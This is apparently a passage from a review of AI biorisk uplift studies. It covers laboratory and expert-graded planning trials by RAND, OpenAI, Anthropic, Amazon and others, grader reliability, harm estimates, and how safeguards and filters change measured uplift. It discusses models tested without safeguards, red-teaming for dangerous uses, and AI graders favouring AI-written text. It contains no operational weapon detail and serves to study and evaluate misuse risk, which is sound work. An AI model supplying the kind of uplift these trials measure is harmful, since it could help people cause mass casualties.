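The trial's results on longer, harder tasks give more support to the sceptics. Few participants assembled the DNA or produced the virus, and only nine of the 153 completed all three core tasks. But according to the recoding, many of the AI group's failures on the DNA task came from a bad plan. A better model or a better search could have prevented some of these failures, and they are not evidence that the task requires a skill that can't be taught.

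The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether basic techniques are enough, and less about how quickly people learn them. Weeks of practice with good instructions might be enough for a harmful project that required only routine work, but a project that also required diagnosing unfamiliar failures would need a skill that, by Jia and colleagues' own estimates, takes years to develop. The trial used harmless tasks, so it cannot show which kind of work a harmful project would require. AI might still help with diagnosis, difficult as it is, because the part of tacit knowledge that a model is most likely to supply is expert judgement that people can put into words.

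The September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes included a survey of 637 working scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

These results are observational. The scientists described their own work, there was no comparison group without AI, and recruitment through online panels may have overrepresented frequent AI users. The bottleneck could also move towards experiments even if AI sped them up, as long as it sped up the earlier stages more. The survey supports the idea that laboratory work limits what AI can add, but it does not show that tacit knowledge is the reason. Working scientists are unlikely to be held back by a lack of beginners' skills, and experiments take time and equipment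 however skilled the person is.

The survey also suggests how much work it takes to catch a model's mistakes. Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Trained scientists can do this checking, but many of the novices in the trial could not, and 27 of them took the wrong pieces of DNA into their final attempt.

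## What expert-graded planning trials show

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and they have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. AI companies have more often run planning trials, in which participants write a plan for a harmful project, some with an AI model and some without. Experts grade the plans without knowing which had AI help, and the difference between the groups' average grades is an estimate of uplift.

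A planning trial can pose the dangerous task itself and cover the whole project, because nobody carries out the plans. The drawback is that its outcome is an expert's opinion. In Active Site's laboratory trial, researchers could see whether the cells grew, but graders in a planning trial have to judge whether they would have grown.

### How experts grade a plan

Some graders use a checklist, with points for each element a working plan needs. Others rate, for example, how accurate a stage is from 0 to 10, or how likely it is to succeed. Usually several experts grade each plan and the researchers average their scores.

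An average can be misleading, because a plan works only if all its stages work. Suppose a plan has m stages, and stage i has a probability pᵢ of working if the earlier stages have worked. Then:

average grade = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

chance that the plan works = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

If nine of a plan's ten stages are certain to work and the tenth is certain to fail, the average chance of success per stage is 90%, but the plan's chance of success is zero. AI help could therefore raise the average from 60% to 90% without making the plan any more likely to succeed.

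Anthropic argues that researchers should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. Most planning trials have made that comparison.

### The 2024 trials

In January 2024 RAND published a trial with 15 teams, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot from summer 2023. The teams had up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Experts did not find the AI-assisted plans significantly more or less viable. Gupta and colleagues give the P-value as 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

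With so few teams, the RAND study could reliably detect only a very large effect. Even if RAND had split the teams evenly between two conditions, an 80% chance of detecting a difference would have required a true difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, enough to put the average AI team above roughly 94% of the internet teams. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post, highlights another limitation that RAND acknowledged. The results were sensitive to who was in each team, so one able biologist could matter more than a chatbot. Some participants also complained that the models refused requests or gave vague answers, so the result partly reflects the safeguards of the time.

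RAND's trial measured how viable written attack plans were, not how likely anyone was to carry one out. RAND's conclusion that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack therefore goes further than the evidence.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared about a week later. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students.

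OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, and not large enough to be conclusive. A forum post about the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, but the trial could not have established that there was no effect. If scores typically varied by 2 points from person to person, a trial with groups of about 25 would reliably detect only a gain of 1.6 points or more, so it would usually have missed a true gain of 0.88.

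### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary of earlier work. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this as the only such trial among seven AI companies, apparently not counting OpenAI's from 2024.

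People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. If the internet group scored 25%, the figure Ho and Berg cite from Anthropic's report, the Claude groups scored about 63% and 43%. These gains are much larger than those in the 2024 trials, but they come from very few people.

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview described a trial with more skilled participants. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure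 fail.

The reported averages are 0.64 of the available points with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a gain of 27 percentage points. *Section 2*, a set of published notes on the system card, gives 0.27 as the lowest control average, which would make the gain 37 points. The two control averages may come from different groups, because the card also shows an internet-only group from an earlier trial. That group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the groups are not interchangeable. With either control average, AI helped these biologists write better protocols, and Anthropic describes the difference from the internet group as significant.

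Protocols written with Mythos Preview, however, had 4.3 critical failures on average. The best had two, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if the average fell below 1.8.

If each of the 18 critical failures occurred independently and with equal probability, an average of 4.3 for Mythos Preview users would mean that about 0.7% of their protocols had none, since (1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.007. For Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6, the share would be about 0.03%. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the share would rise 27-fold but by less than one percentage point. At Anthropic's threshold of 1.8, it would be 15%. These estimates are rough, and the true shares are probably higher because real errors tend to cluster in the weaker protocols, but they show how a large gain in points can still leave almost no working plans.

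Counting critical failures is also a limited measure because it assesses a plan only as written. Someone who tried a flawed protocol might discover the mistake and correct it. On the other hand, Anthropic cautions that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out, including for experts.

The ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 for those who used its successor. Chance or the extra day could explain this, so differences between groups of ten are weak evidence. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols with no human participant, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists' protocols. This small comparison showed no visible benefit from having someone with a biology doctorate work with the model.

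Anthropic also asked ten biologists with doctorates to devise a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview's help. No grader judged any plan both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but does not describe a control group that worked without the model, so graders had to imagine what the same person would have written without AI.

The same problem affects the most striking result in Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each teamed up with an expert in using language models. The teams worked on the defensive problem of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the non-specialists' lack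 of specialist knowledge.

That may be right, but if all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). No team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show that the specialists would otherwise have won. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but this is an informed guess, since the time saved was not measured.

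In a separate exercise with Mythos 5, each of five teams had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of a harmful scenario, yet every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach its threshold for replacing world-leading specialists, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

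### The Amazon and Nemesys study

The largest planning trial came out in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the security consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, whom they call red teams. (The group sizes in their results add up to 531.)

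Participants in the biology scenario had completed at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a life sciences degree. Gupta and colleagues excluded more skilled people partly out of concern that their existing ability would inflate the measured effect, but a proper control group would prevent this, since skilled people without AI would also score higher. Their better reason was that safety policies mostly concern whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lack them. Because of this exclusion, the study cannot show how much AI helps trained biologists.

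The researchers divided participants into three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | Biology participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with AI | 45 |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | – | 45 |
| AI only | Wrote a plan with AI | – | 49 |

This design estimates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from writing a plan with AI, estimated by comparing the AI-only group with everyone who wrote a plan using a search engine. Revisionist uplift is the gain from revising an existing plan with AI, estimated by comparing the crossover group's second version with its first.

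Nobody revised a plan with only a search engine, so any improvement on the second day combines the effect of AI with the effect of four more hours' work. This flaw would tend to make AI look more helpful than it was, so a finding of no uplift from revision is more convincing than a finding of uplift would have been.

At least two technical experts and two experts on the operations of violent groups graded each plan. If their scores differed too much, another expert joined them. Graders rated each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. They did not mark down a brief answer if they were fairly sure its writer could have supplied the detail. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. Staff removed remarks that would have revealed the use of AI.

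### A decision rule set in advance

Gupta and colleagues decided before the trial what would count as material uplift. On at least one measure, the gain had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and it had to be at least a tenth of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for writing a plan and for revising one. If R is the range of the measure, the size requirement is:

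generative gain ≥ 0.1 × R and revisionist gain ≥ 0.1 × R

Setting the rule in advance has the same advantage as pre-registration, but this rule is strict. A model that greatly helped people starting from nothing but did not help them revise would not meet the definition. In the chemical scenario, AI improved some operational aspects of revised plans, but the study did not count this as material uplift.

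For some biology measures, the size requirement was impossible to meet. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, so even if they had rated every unassisted plan at zero, the gain would have been 7 percentage points, below the required 10. Even a sevenfold increase, from 1% to 7%, would not count. Other measures, such as accuracy and completeness, could have met the requirement, so the biology result does not depend on this problem alone.

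### Expert-level answers without material uplift

Experts also rated the scientific instruction in the AI-assisted plans on a four-point scale, on which the third point meant as good as an expert's.

| Scenario | AI-assisted plans | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

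In biology, about 18 of the 94 plans (19%) earned the rating. This passed the study's separate 10% threshold for expert-level instruction, but the study found no material uplift. Both results can be true because the 19% covers only plans written or revised with AI and has no comparison group. AI would have added 3 percentage points if 16% of plans written with a search engine had earned the same rating, and 19 points if none had.

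The difference is even clearer in the chemical and radiological scenarios. Experts gave almost the same share of plans a high rating in both, yet the study found material uplift only in the radiological one. No one could have told this from the quality ratings alone. The ratings are therefore closer to a benchmark score than to a measure of uplift, even though people took part in the study.

The biology result is the best evidence so far that a model can give some novices expert-level instruction without materially improving novices' plans on average. It is weaker evidence that the model gave no help at all. With 49 AI users and 90 comparison plans, the trial could reliably detect a gain on a single measure only if it was about half a standard deviation or more, and the gain had to be larger still after correcting for multiple tests. Participants also had only hours to work, while a determined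 person might have months.

Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training and content filters, and that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

### When the comparison is another model

Planning trials have used different baselines. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview card that it measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. Gupta and colleagues used an ordinary search engine as the baseline. Reflection, which makes open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model.

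According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They were not told which model they had and could not consult anything else. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and 20% of the final score depended on how far through the sequence of stages a plan would have got.

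The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

This trial asks what releasing Beam would add to the help people can already get from another open model. In the notation for uplift, with Y(0) as the result using only the internet, the comparison is:

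{E[Y(Beam)] − E[Y(0)]} − {E[Y(Kimi)] − E[Y(0)]} = E[Y(Beam)] − E[Y(Kimi)]

The internet baseline cancels out, so two models that gave people the same large amount of help would produce the same difference, zero, as two models that gave none. Reflection's question is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but on its own it does not address the "boiling frog" problem, in which small gains add up from model to model.

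Reflection nevertheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The comparison between the models cannot support this, but the low scores offer some support. Since nobody could score below zero, Beam cannot have raised its group's average by more than 0.4 points. However, a group of ten is too small to rule out that a model helps a minority of novices. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, there would still be a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten would write one.

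Knowledge of virology also doesn't explain why the Kimi group did better, since Beam scored 52.0% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. The most likely explanation is chance, but Beam may also have refused more often. In a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused about 65% and Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. If refusals caused the low scores, the trial measured Beam's safety training more than its ability to help.

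### How far to trust the grades

Expert grades are judgements of plausibility, and the experts in the Amazon study often disagreed. Technical experts estimated that the AI-assisted biology plans had, on average, a 2.6% chance of causing the intended number of casualties. Operational experts put the average for the same plans at 19.6%, more than seven times as high. Some disagreement is natural because the two panels had different knowledge, but their estimates cannot both be close to the truth.

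If graders overrate every plan by 10 points, the absolute ratings are wrong, but the error cancels out of the uplift estimate when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. It does not cancel out if graders make different errors about plans written with AI. A language model can make a weak plan sound fluent and complete, and a grader may give credit for that. Anthropic's red-teamers, the experts who probed Mythos Preview for dangerous uses, noticed that speculation in its answers sounded as confident as established fact. One of them warned that the model may seem most helpful in subjects where users cannot recognise its errors.

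Hiding which plans had AI help reduces this risk only if graders cannot guess. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) tested whether reviewers could tell who wrote 32 anonymous one-page research proposals, 24 of them written by AI. Two AI reviewers correctly identified every proposal as human- or AI-written. Human reviewers relied on mostly the same cues but were less consistent. If graders in a planning trial can pick up these cues, the grading is only partly blind. Researchers could check this by asking graders to guess which plans had AI help.

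The physics study also gives a reason not to replace human graders with AI. All four AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point higher than human-written ones, while the human reviewers showed no such bias. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI could give preliminary scores to save money, provided that researchers check it carefully against human experts. Without that check, a planning trial could show uplift only because the AI grader gave higher scores to the model's style.

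Companies also run most of these trials on their own models and choose the task, the comparison and the threshold. Outside graders such as Deloitte help but do not control the design. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace world-leading specialists. It objects that the decision relies heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment. It recommends that Anthropic recruit more experts and give an outside assessor access to the unpublished evidence.

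More graders would make the scores steadier, but the graders could all have the same mistaken idea of what works. The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial overestimated by a wide margin how well novices would do. Researchers could test graders directly by having them score plans for harmless laboratory tasks and then having other people carry out those plans.

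## What lies between a person's gain and real harm

The last premise in the argument from score to harm is that someone attempts harm with a model's help and succeeds. No trial can test this, so anyone who wants a figure for harm has to assemble it from separate estimates. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do so in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common danger limits across AI companies, by multiplying three quantities:

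E[H] = N × P × h

N is the expected number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success, measured in deaths, for example. Analysts multiply these for each kind of actor and attack, then add up the results.

AI could raise any of the three terms. If it raised each by 20%, expected harm would rise by about 73%, since 1.2³ ≈ 1.73. But benchmarks and trials provide evidence on only one of the three terms.

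| Evidence | Attempts (N) | Chance of success (P) | Harm from a success (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | None | What a model can answer about some steps | None |
| Trials with written questions | None | People's gain on written parts of the work | None |
| Laboratory trials | None | People's gain on harmless versions of some steps | None |
| Planning trials | None | Experts' opinions of whole plans | At most, experts' opinions |
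| Case histories and expert surveys | Rough estimates | Rough estimates | Rough estimates |

Trials cannot observe N because participants attempt the task at the researchers' request. They cannot observe h because nobody comes to harm.

Analysts can check their estimates of cybercrime against records of real attacks. Anterola and colleagues say that in biology none of the three terms can be observed, and any figures are expert judgements that nobody can test against outcomes. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

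In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate N anyway, for individuals or very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. Past cases of people seeking unconventional weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science and engineering graduates. A comparison with other rare kinds of violence suggested 0.1 per million people. Forecasters gave figures as high as 100 per million for biologists with doctorates, though Righetti suspects that some misread the question. Public records may also miss most attempts. For one toxin, they show about one US incident every three years, but some experts believed the true number was over ten a year.

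The third term, h, depends heavily on very rare disasters. Most of the estimates that Righetti compared put the average death toll of such an epidemic between 1 and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

AI might also change how many people try. Someone who expects to fail may not bother, so a tool that makes success more likely could raise N as well as P. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. But Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier to plan, so it may give a violent person no new reason to choose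 biology.

### How gains at single steps combine

P is itself a product, because an attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does. Here is an invented five-step project in which success at one step is unrelated to success at the others.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
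| AI doubles success at step 3 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 4 |
| AI multiplies success at every step by 1.4 | 70% | 56% | 28% | 14% | 7% | 10.8 |

In the second row, a trial of step 3 alone would show a gain of 20 percentage points. Over the whole project, that gain adds two successes in 10,000 attempts, and it would add none if step 5 were impossible.

In the third row, the gains at steps 4 and 5 are only 4 and 2 points. Detecting them reliably would take roughly 1,000 people per group for step 4 and 2,200 for step 5. Yet the five gains together multiply overall success by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. Small trials could therefore show no significant effect at the hardest steps even though the chance of finishing had risen fivefold.

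The figure of 1.4 is close to Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, but that estimate is too uncertain to usefully raise to the fifth power. Its 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so if the same effect applied at all five steps, the interval for the whole project would run from 0.2 to 123. The steps also cannot all improve by the same factor, because a step at which 80% of people already succeed can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most.

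Real steps are also correlated, because a person who is good at one is often good at the next. Suppose 10% of people succeed at each of five steps. If the steps are independent, one person in 100,000 completes all five. If the same people succeed at every step, 10% complete all five. If AI then raises the success rate at each step to 14%, overall success with independent steps rises 5.4-fold, but only to about 5 in 100,000. With perfectly correlated steps, it rises only 1.4-fold, from 10% to 14%, but that is 4,000 more successes per 100,000 people. Correlation therefore makes the relative gain smaller and can make the absolute gain much larger.

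Hong and colleagues' data show signs of this. In the internet group, 12% produced the harmless virus and 18% assembled the DNA. Everyone who produced the virus had to grow cells first, so if success at producing the virus and assembling the DNA were unrelated, about 2% of the group, or one or two people, would have completed all three core tasks, but five people did. The numbers are small, but multiplying the success rates from separate tasks would have underestimated how many people could complete all three.

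Anterola and colleagues note that multiplying the probabilities of each step is exact if each probability describes people who have already got through the earlier steps. They also warn that a simple chain understates the risk when a step has more than one route. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance of getting through. Repeated tries have a similar effect. A step that has a 5% chance of working on each try has a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

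### Participants and the people of concern

Repeated tries take time. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had at most 156 hours and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined person might continue for years. The extra time would raise that person's chance of success, but it wouldn't necessarily raise uplift, because someone using only the internet would also have longer to learn. If AI only saves time, it helps less when there is no deadline.

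The participants also had different motives from someone bent on harm, since they received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Such a person might persist after failures that would make a paid student give up, but would also have to work in secret. Secrecy could make a chatbot more useful, because the person cannot safely ask a colleague for advice. The trial's ban on email and messaging was fairly realistic in this respect, although someone might still ask for help under a false pretext.

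Money matters because a person acting alone may be unable to afford a laboratory like the one the trial supplied, while a wealthy group may be able to hire people who have the skills a chatbot offers.

Groups can also divide the work. If each of three people has an independent 10% chance of mastering a step, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them will. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn information into practical ability more easily than lone individuals, because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders at a laboratory already have access. States probably gain less in relative terms because they start with more, though a modest gain could still matter to a state with the specialists and advanced facilities to use it. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating from one type of user to another.

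Most trials have studied individuals. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes the biosecurity specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field's focus on a "lone wolf" leaves terrorist groups and states too little studied.

### Trained people or novices

There is a good case for worrying more about trained people. They are better able to use a model's answers, and they may lack only one or two of the necessary skills. Someone with a 90% chance at four of the five invented steps and a 10% chance at the fifth would succeed overall 6.6% of the time. Doubling the chance at the weak step raises that to 13.1%, which adds about 656 successes per 10,000 attempts, compared with the two added by doubling one step for the novices in the table.

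Trained people would probably also be the first to benefit from a new model, so a company that waits for a trial to show uplift in novices may get its warning late. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom appear to have had a science or engineering degree.

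Novices, however, far outnumber trained biologists. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million others are science and engineering graduates, and another 200 million people might have the necessary resources. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause an epidemic, that would be 0.15 biologists, 20 graduates and 200 others.

Which group matters more depends on how many hard steps remain. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson model a chain of steps and find that the few powerful actors pose the greater risk when the chain is long, but the many weaker actors can overtake them when it is shorter. Suppose 1,000 experts each have a 50% chance of completing any given step, and a million novices each have a 10% chance. With six independent steps, about 16 experts and one novice would succeed. With three steps, about 125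 experts and 1,000 novices would succeed.

Righetti's model shows the same reversal. At baseline, its central estimates imply that biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of expected attempts by capable people. Righetti then considers a future AI that raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%, and the share of these biologists from 20% to 40%. The AI also makes non-biologists about twice as willing to try. In that scenario, the biologists' share of expected attempts falls to about 20%, and science graduates account for about 60%.

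In this scenario the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of a deliberate epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90% ranges are wide, at 146 to 35,000 for the first estimate and about 1,000 to 305,000 for the second.

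Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were similar, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their figures, so this agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

The scenario also assumes a larger gain than Hong and colleagues' trial found. The upper end of the trial's 95% confidence interval was 6.9 percentage points. The trial doesn't rule out Righetti's scenario, which involves different participants, tasks and models. But if AI still gives novices little help with lab work, the trained minority is probably the greater concern.

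### Models with and without safeguards

Many of the trials used models without their safety filters. These trials estimate how much help people could get if the safeguards were absent or failed, not how much they would get from the public product, which may refuse the most relevant requests. A trial of the public product reflects the safeguards in place at the time, so its result would not apply if the company loosened the filter, or if someone stole the model or published it for anyone to run.

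Researchers cannot account for refusals by subtracting the refusal rate from the measured uplift, because the effect depends on which requests the model refuses. Refusing 10% of requests may remove all of the uplift if those requests concern the one step that a user cannot manage alone, while refusing 60% may remove almost none if the answers are easy to find in a textbook.

Anterola and colleagues handle the difference with a multiplier that depends on how a model is released. It is 1 for a publicly available, company-hosted model, lower for one with restricted access, and can be above 1 for one that is freely downloadable. This makes the assumption visible, but the multipliers in their worked example on cybercrime are illustrative guesses, which they say independent audits would have to replace.

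*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) compares the expected harm if people have a safeguarded assistant with the expected harm if they have none. If the safeguards take up more of a user's time than the assistant saves, the assistant adds no risk. But the calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it leaves out anyone who would try only because the assistant exists.

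The phrase "with safeguards" can describe several different products. The model company's own safeguards may refuse a request before it reaches a filter added by another business. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, measured the two layers separately. (Mahato uses "uplift" for changes in benchmark results, not for gains by people.) On one set of legitimate biology questions, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% before any added filter could act, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none.

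Mahato then tested six combinations of model and filter. Two of them blocked sensitive questions more often than matched harmless ones while staying within a limit on interference with ordinary research questions. Both used Claude Opus, which on its own refused sensitive questions 55.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Adding the filters reduced that gap by 4.3 points in one case and left it unchanged in the other, so someone who looked only at the final refusals could have wrongly concluded that the filters worked.

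On 104 new pairs of questions, the two combinations still treated sensitive questions more strictly. But they also interfered with too many harmless ones, with upper confidence bounds of 51.8% and 40.9% against a limit of 20%. Mahato also tried to use AI graders to measure how much risky content remained in the answers, but none was reliable enough. Mahato therefore does not claim that safeguards reduce biological risk. Researchers would have to run a trial with a safeguarded product to find out how much it helps people.

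### The dispute over current risk

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) and concluded that AI-enabled biological harm was a future risk rather than an immediate one. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. The study with the most worrying conclusion had no comparison group with internet access. None of the other three, early trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, established a significant uplift, and the same consultancy was involved in all three.

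Their second objection is that the usual account of the threat is incomplete. Access to information is an early step, and they knew of no study that connected it with later ones, such as obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. They recommend that researchers analyse the whole chain of steps. They also say dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argue that models from 2024 already raise this risk. They claim that language models can put the main elements of technical success into words, and support this with examples such as a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about making a virus in the laboratory, and report that the models gave accurate guidance.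 They believe safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge and poor benchmarks create a false sense of security.

The two papers differ most clearly on how much of the work people can learn from words. Peppin and colleagues regard hands-on skill, equipment and materials as formidable barriers. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* supports this view and argues that assessments also underrate how hard it is to fit a project's stages together. Brent and McKelvey's example of a bomb-maker shows that one determined person could learn difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or whether biology is as learnable.

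They also disagree about what a model has to be compared with. Peppin and colleagues hold that AI adds risk only if it helps more than the internet does. Brent and McKelvey's conversations show what the models could explain. The conversations had no comparison group and nobody followed the instructions, so as evidence they are closer to a benchmark than to an uplift trial.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat missing evidence. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which places the burden of proof on those who see a danger. Brent and McKelvey place it on those who offer reassurance. Small trials cannot settle the disagreement, although Peppin and colleagues sometimes read null results from such trials as if they showed no meaningful effect.

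Later studies have weakened both positions. Peppin and colleagues found no significant uplift over the internet, but Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic have since measured substantial gains on written work. Brent and McKelvey claimed that 2024 models could already guide motivated users to a weapon, but in Hong and colleagues' trial, newer models gave novices little visible help with the core tasks. That trial did not include trained people, for whom the claim may be most plausible.

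Anterola and colleagues take a position between the two. They think the physical barriers still hold but are weakening as laboratory automation and AI design tools improve, so any reassurance needs regular checking. Li and colleagues defended knowledge tests on related grounds in 2024, arguing that the difficulty of getting equipment and materials may not last and that some kinds of knowledge help people overcome it.

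Some evidence that could narrow the dispute is secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and testing is often prohibited because the weapons are so dangerous. Transformer quotes Anthropic as admitting that it has a "limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of such restrictions. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to estimate the number of attempts more precisely than outside researchers can.

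## When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

No ethical trial can use a biological attack as its outcome, so every estimate of AI's effect on that risk relies on proxies. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. A cancer trial may need more than ten years to show whether a drug helps people live longer, so researchers often use an earlier outcome as a proxy, called a surrogate endpoint.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of drugs for early breast cancer after surgery. It took about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to die or relapse. Counting relapses as well as deaths could therefore halve the wait, if a drug's effect on this combined measure predicts its effect on survival. A benchmark score would likewise have to predict uplift to stand in for it.

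### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a strict standard. A proxy deserves the name "surrogate" only if a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment (1 for the new drug, 0 for the comparison), S the proxy and T the true outcome. Prentice wrote the criteria for rates of death or disease over time. For an outcome measured once, with the vertical bar meaning "given", they become:

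1. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among people with the same proxy result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.
2. P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The proxy carries some information about the outcome.
3. E[P(T | S) | Z = 1] ≠ E[P(T | S) | Z = 0]. When the treatment changes the proxy, the change alters the average outcome and does not cancel out.

The first criterion is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the proxy. A cancer drug that shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects would fail this criterion. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

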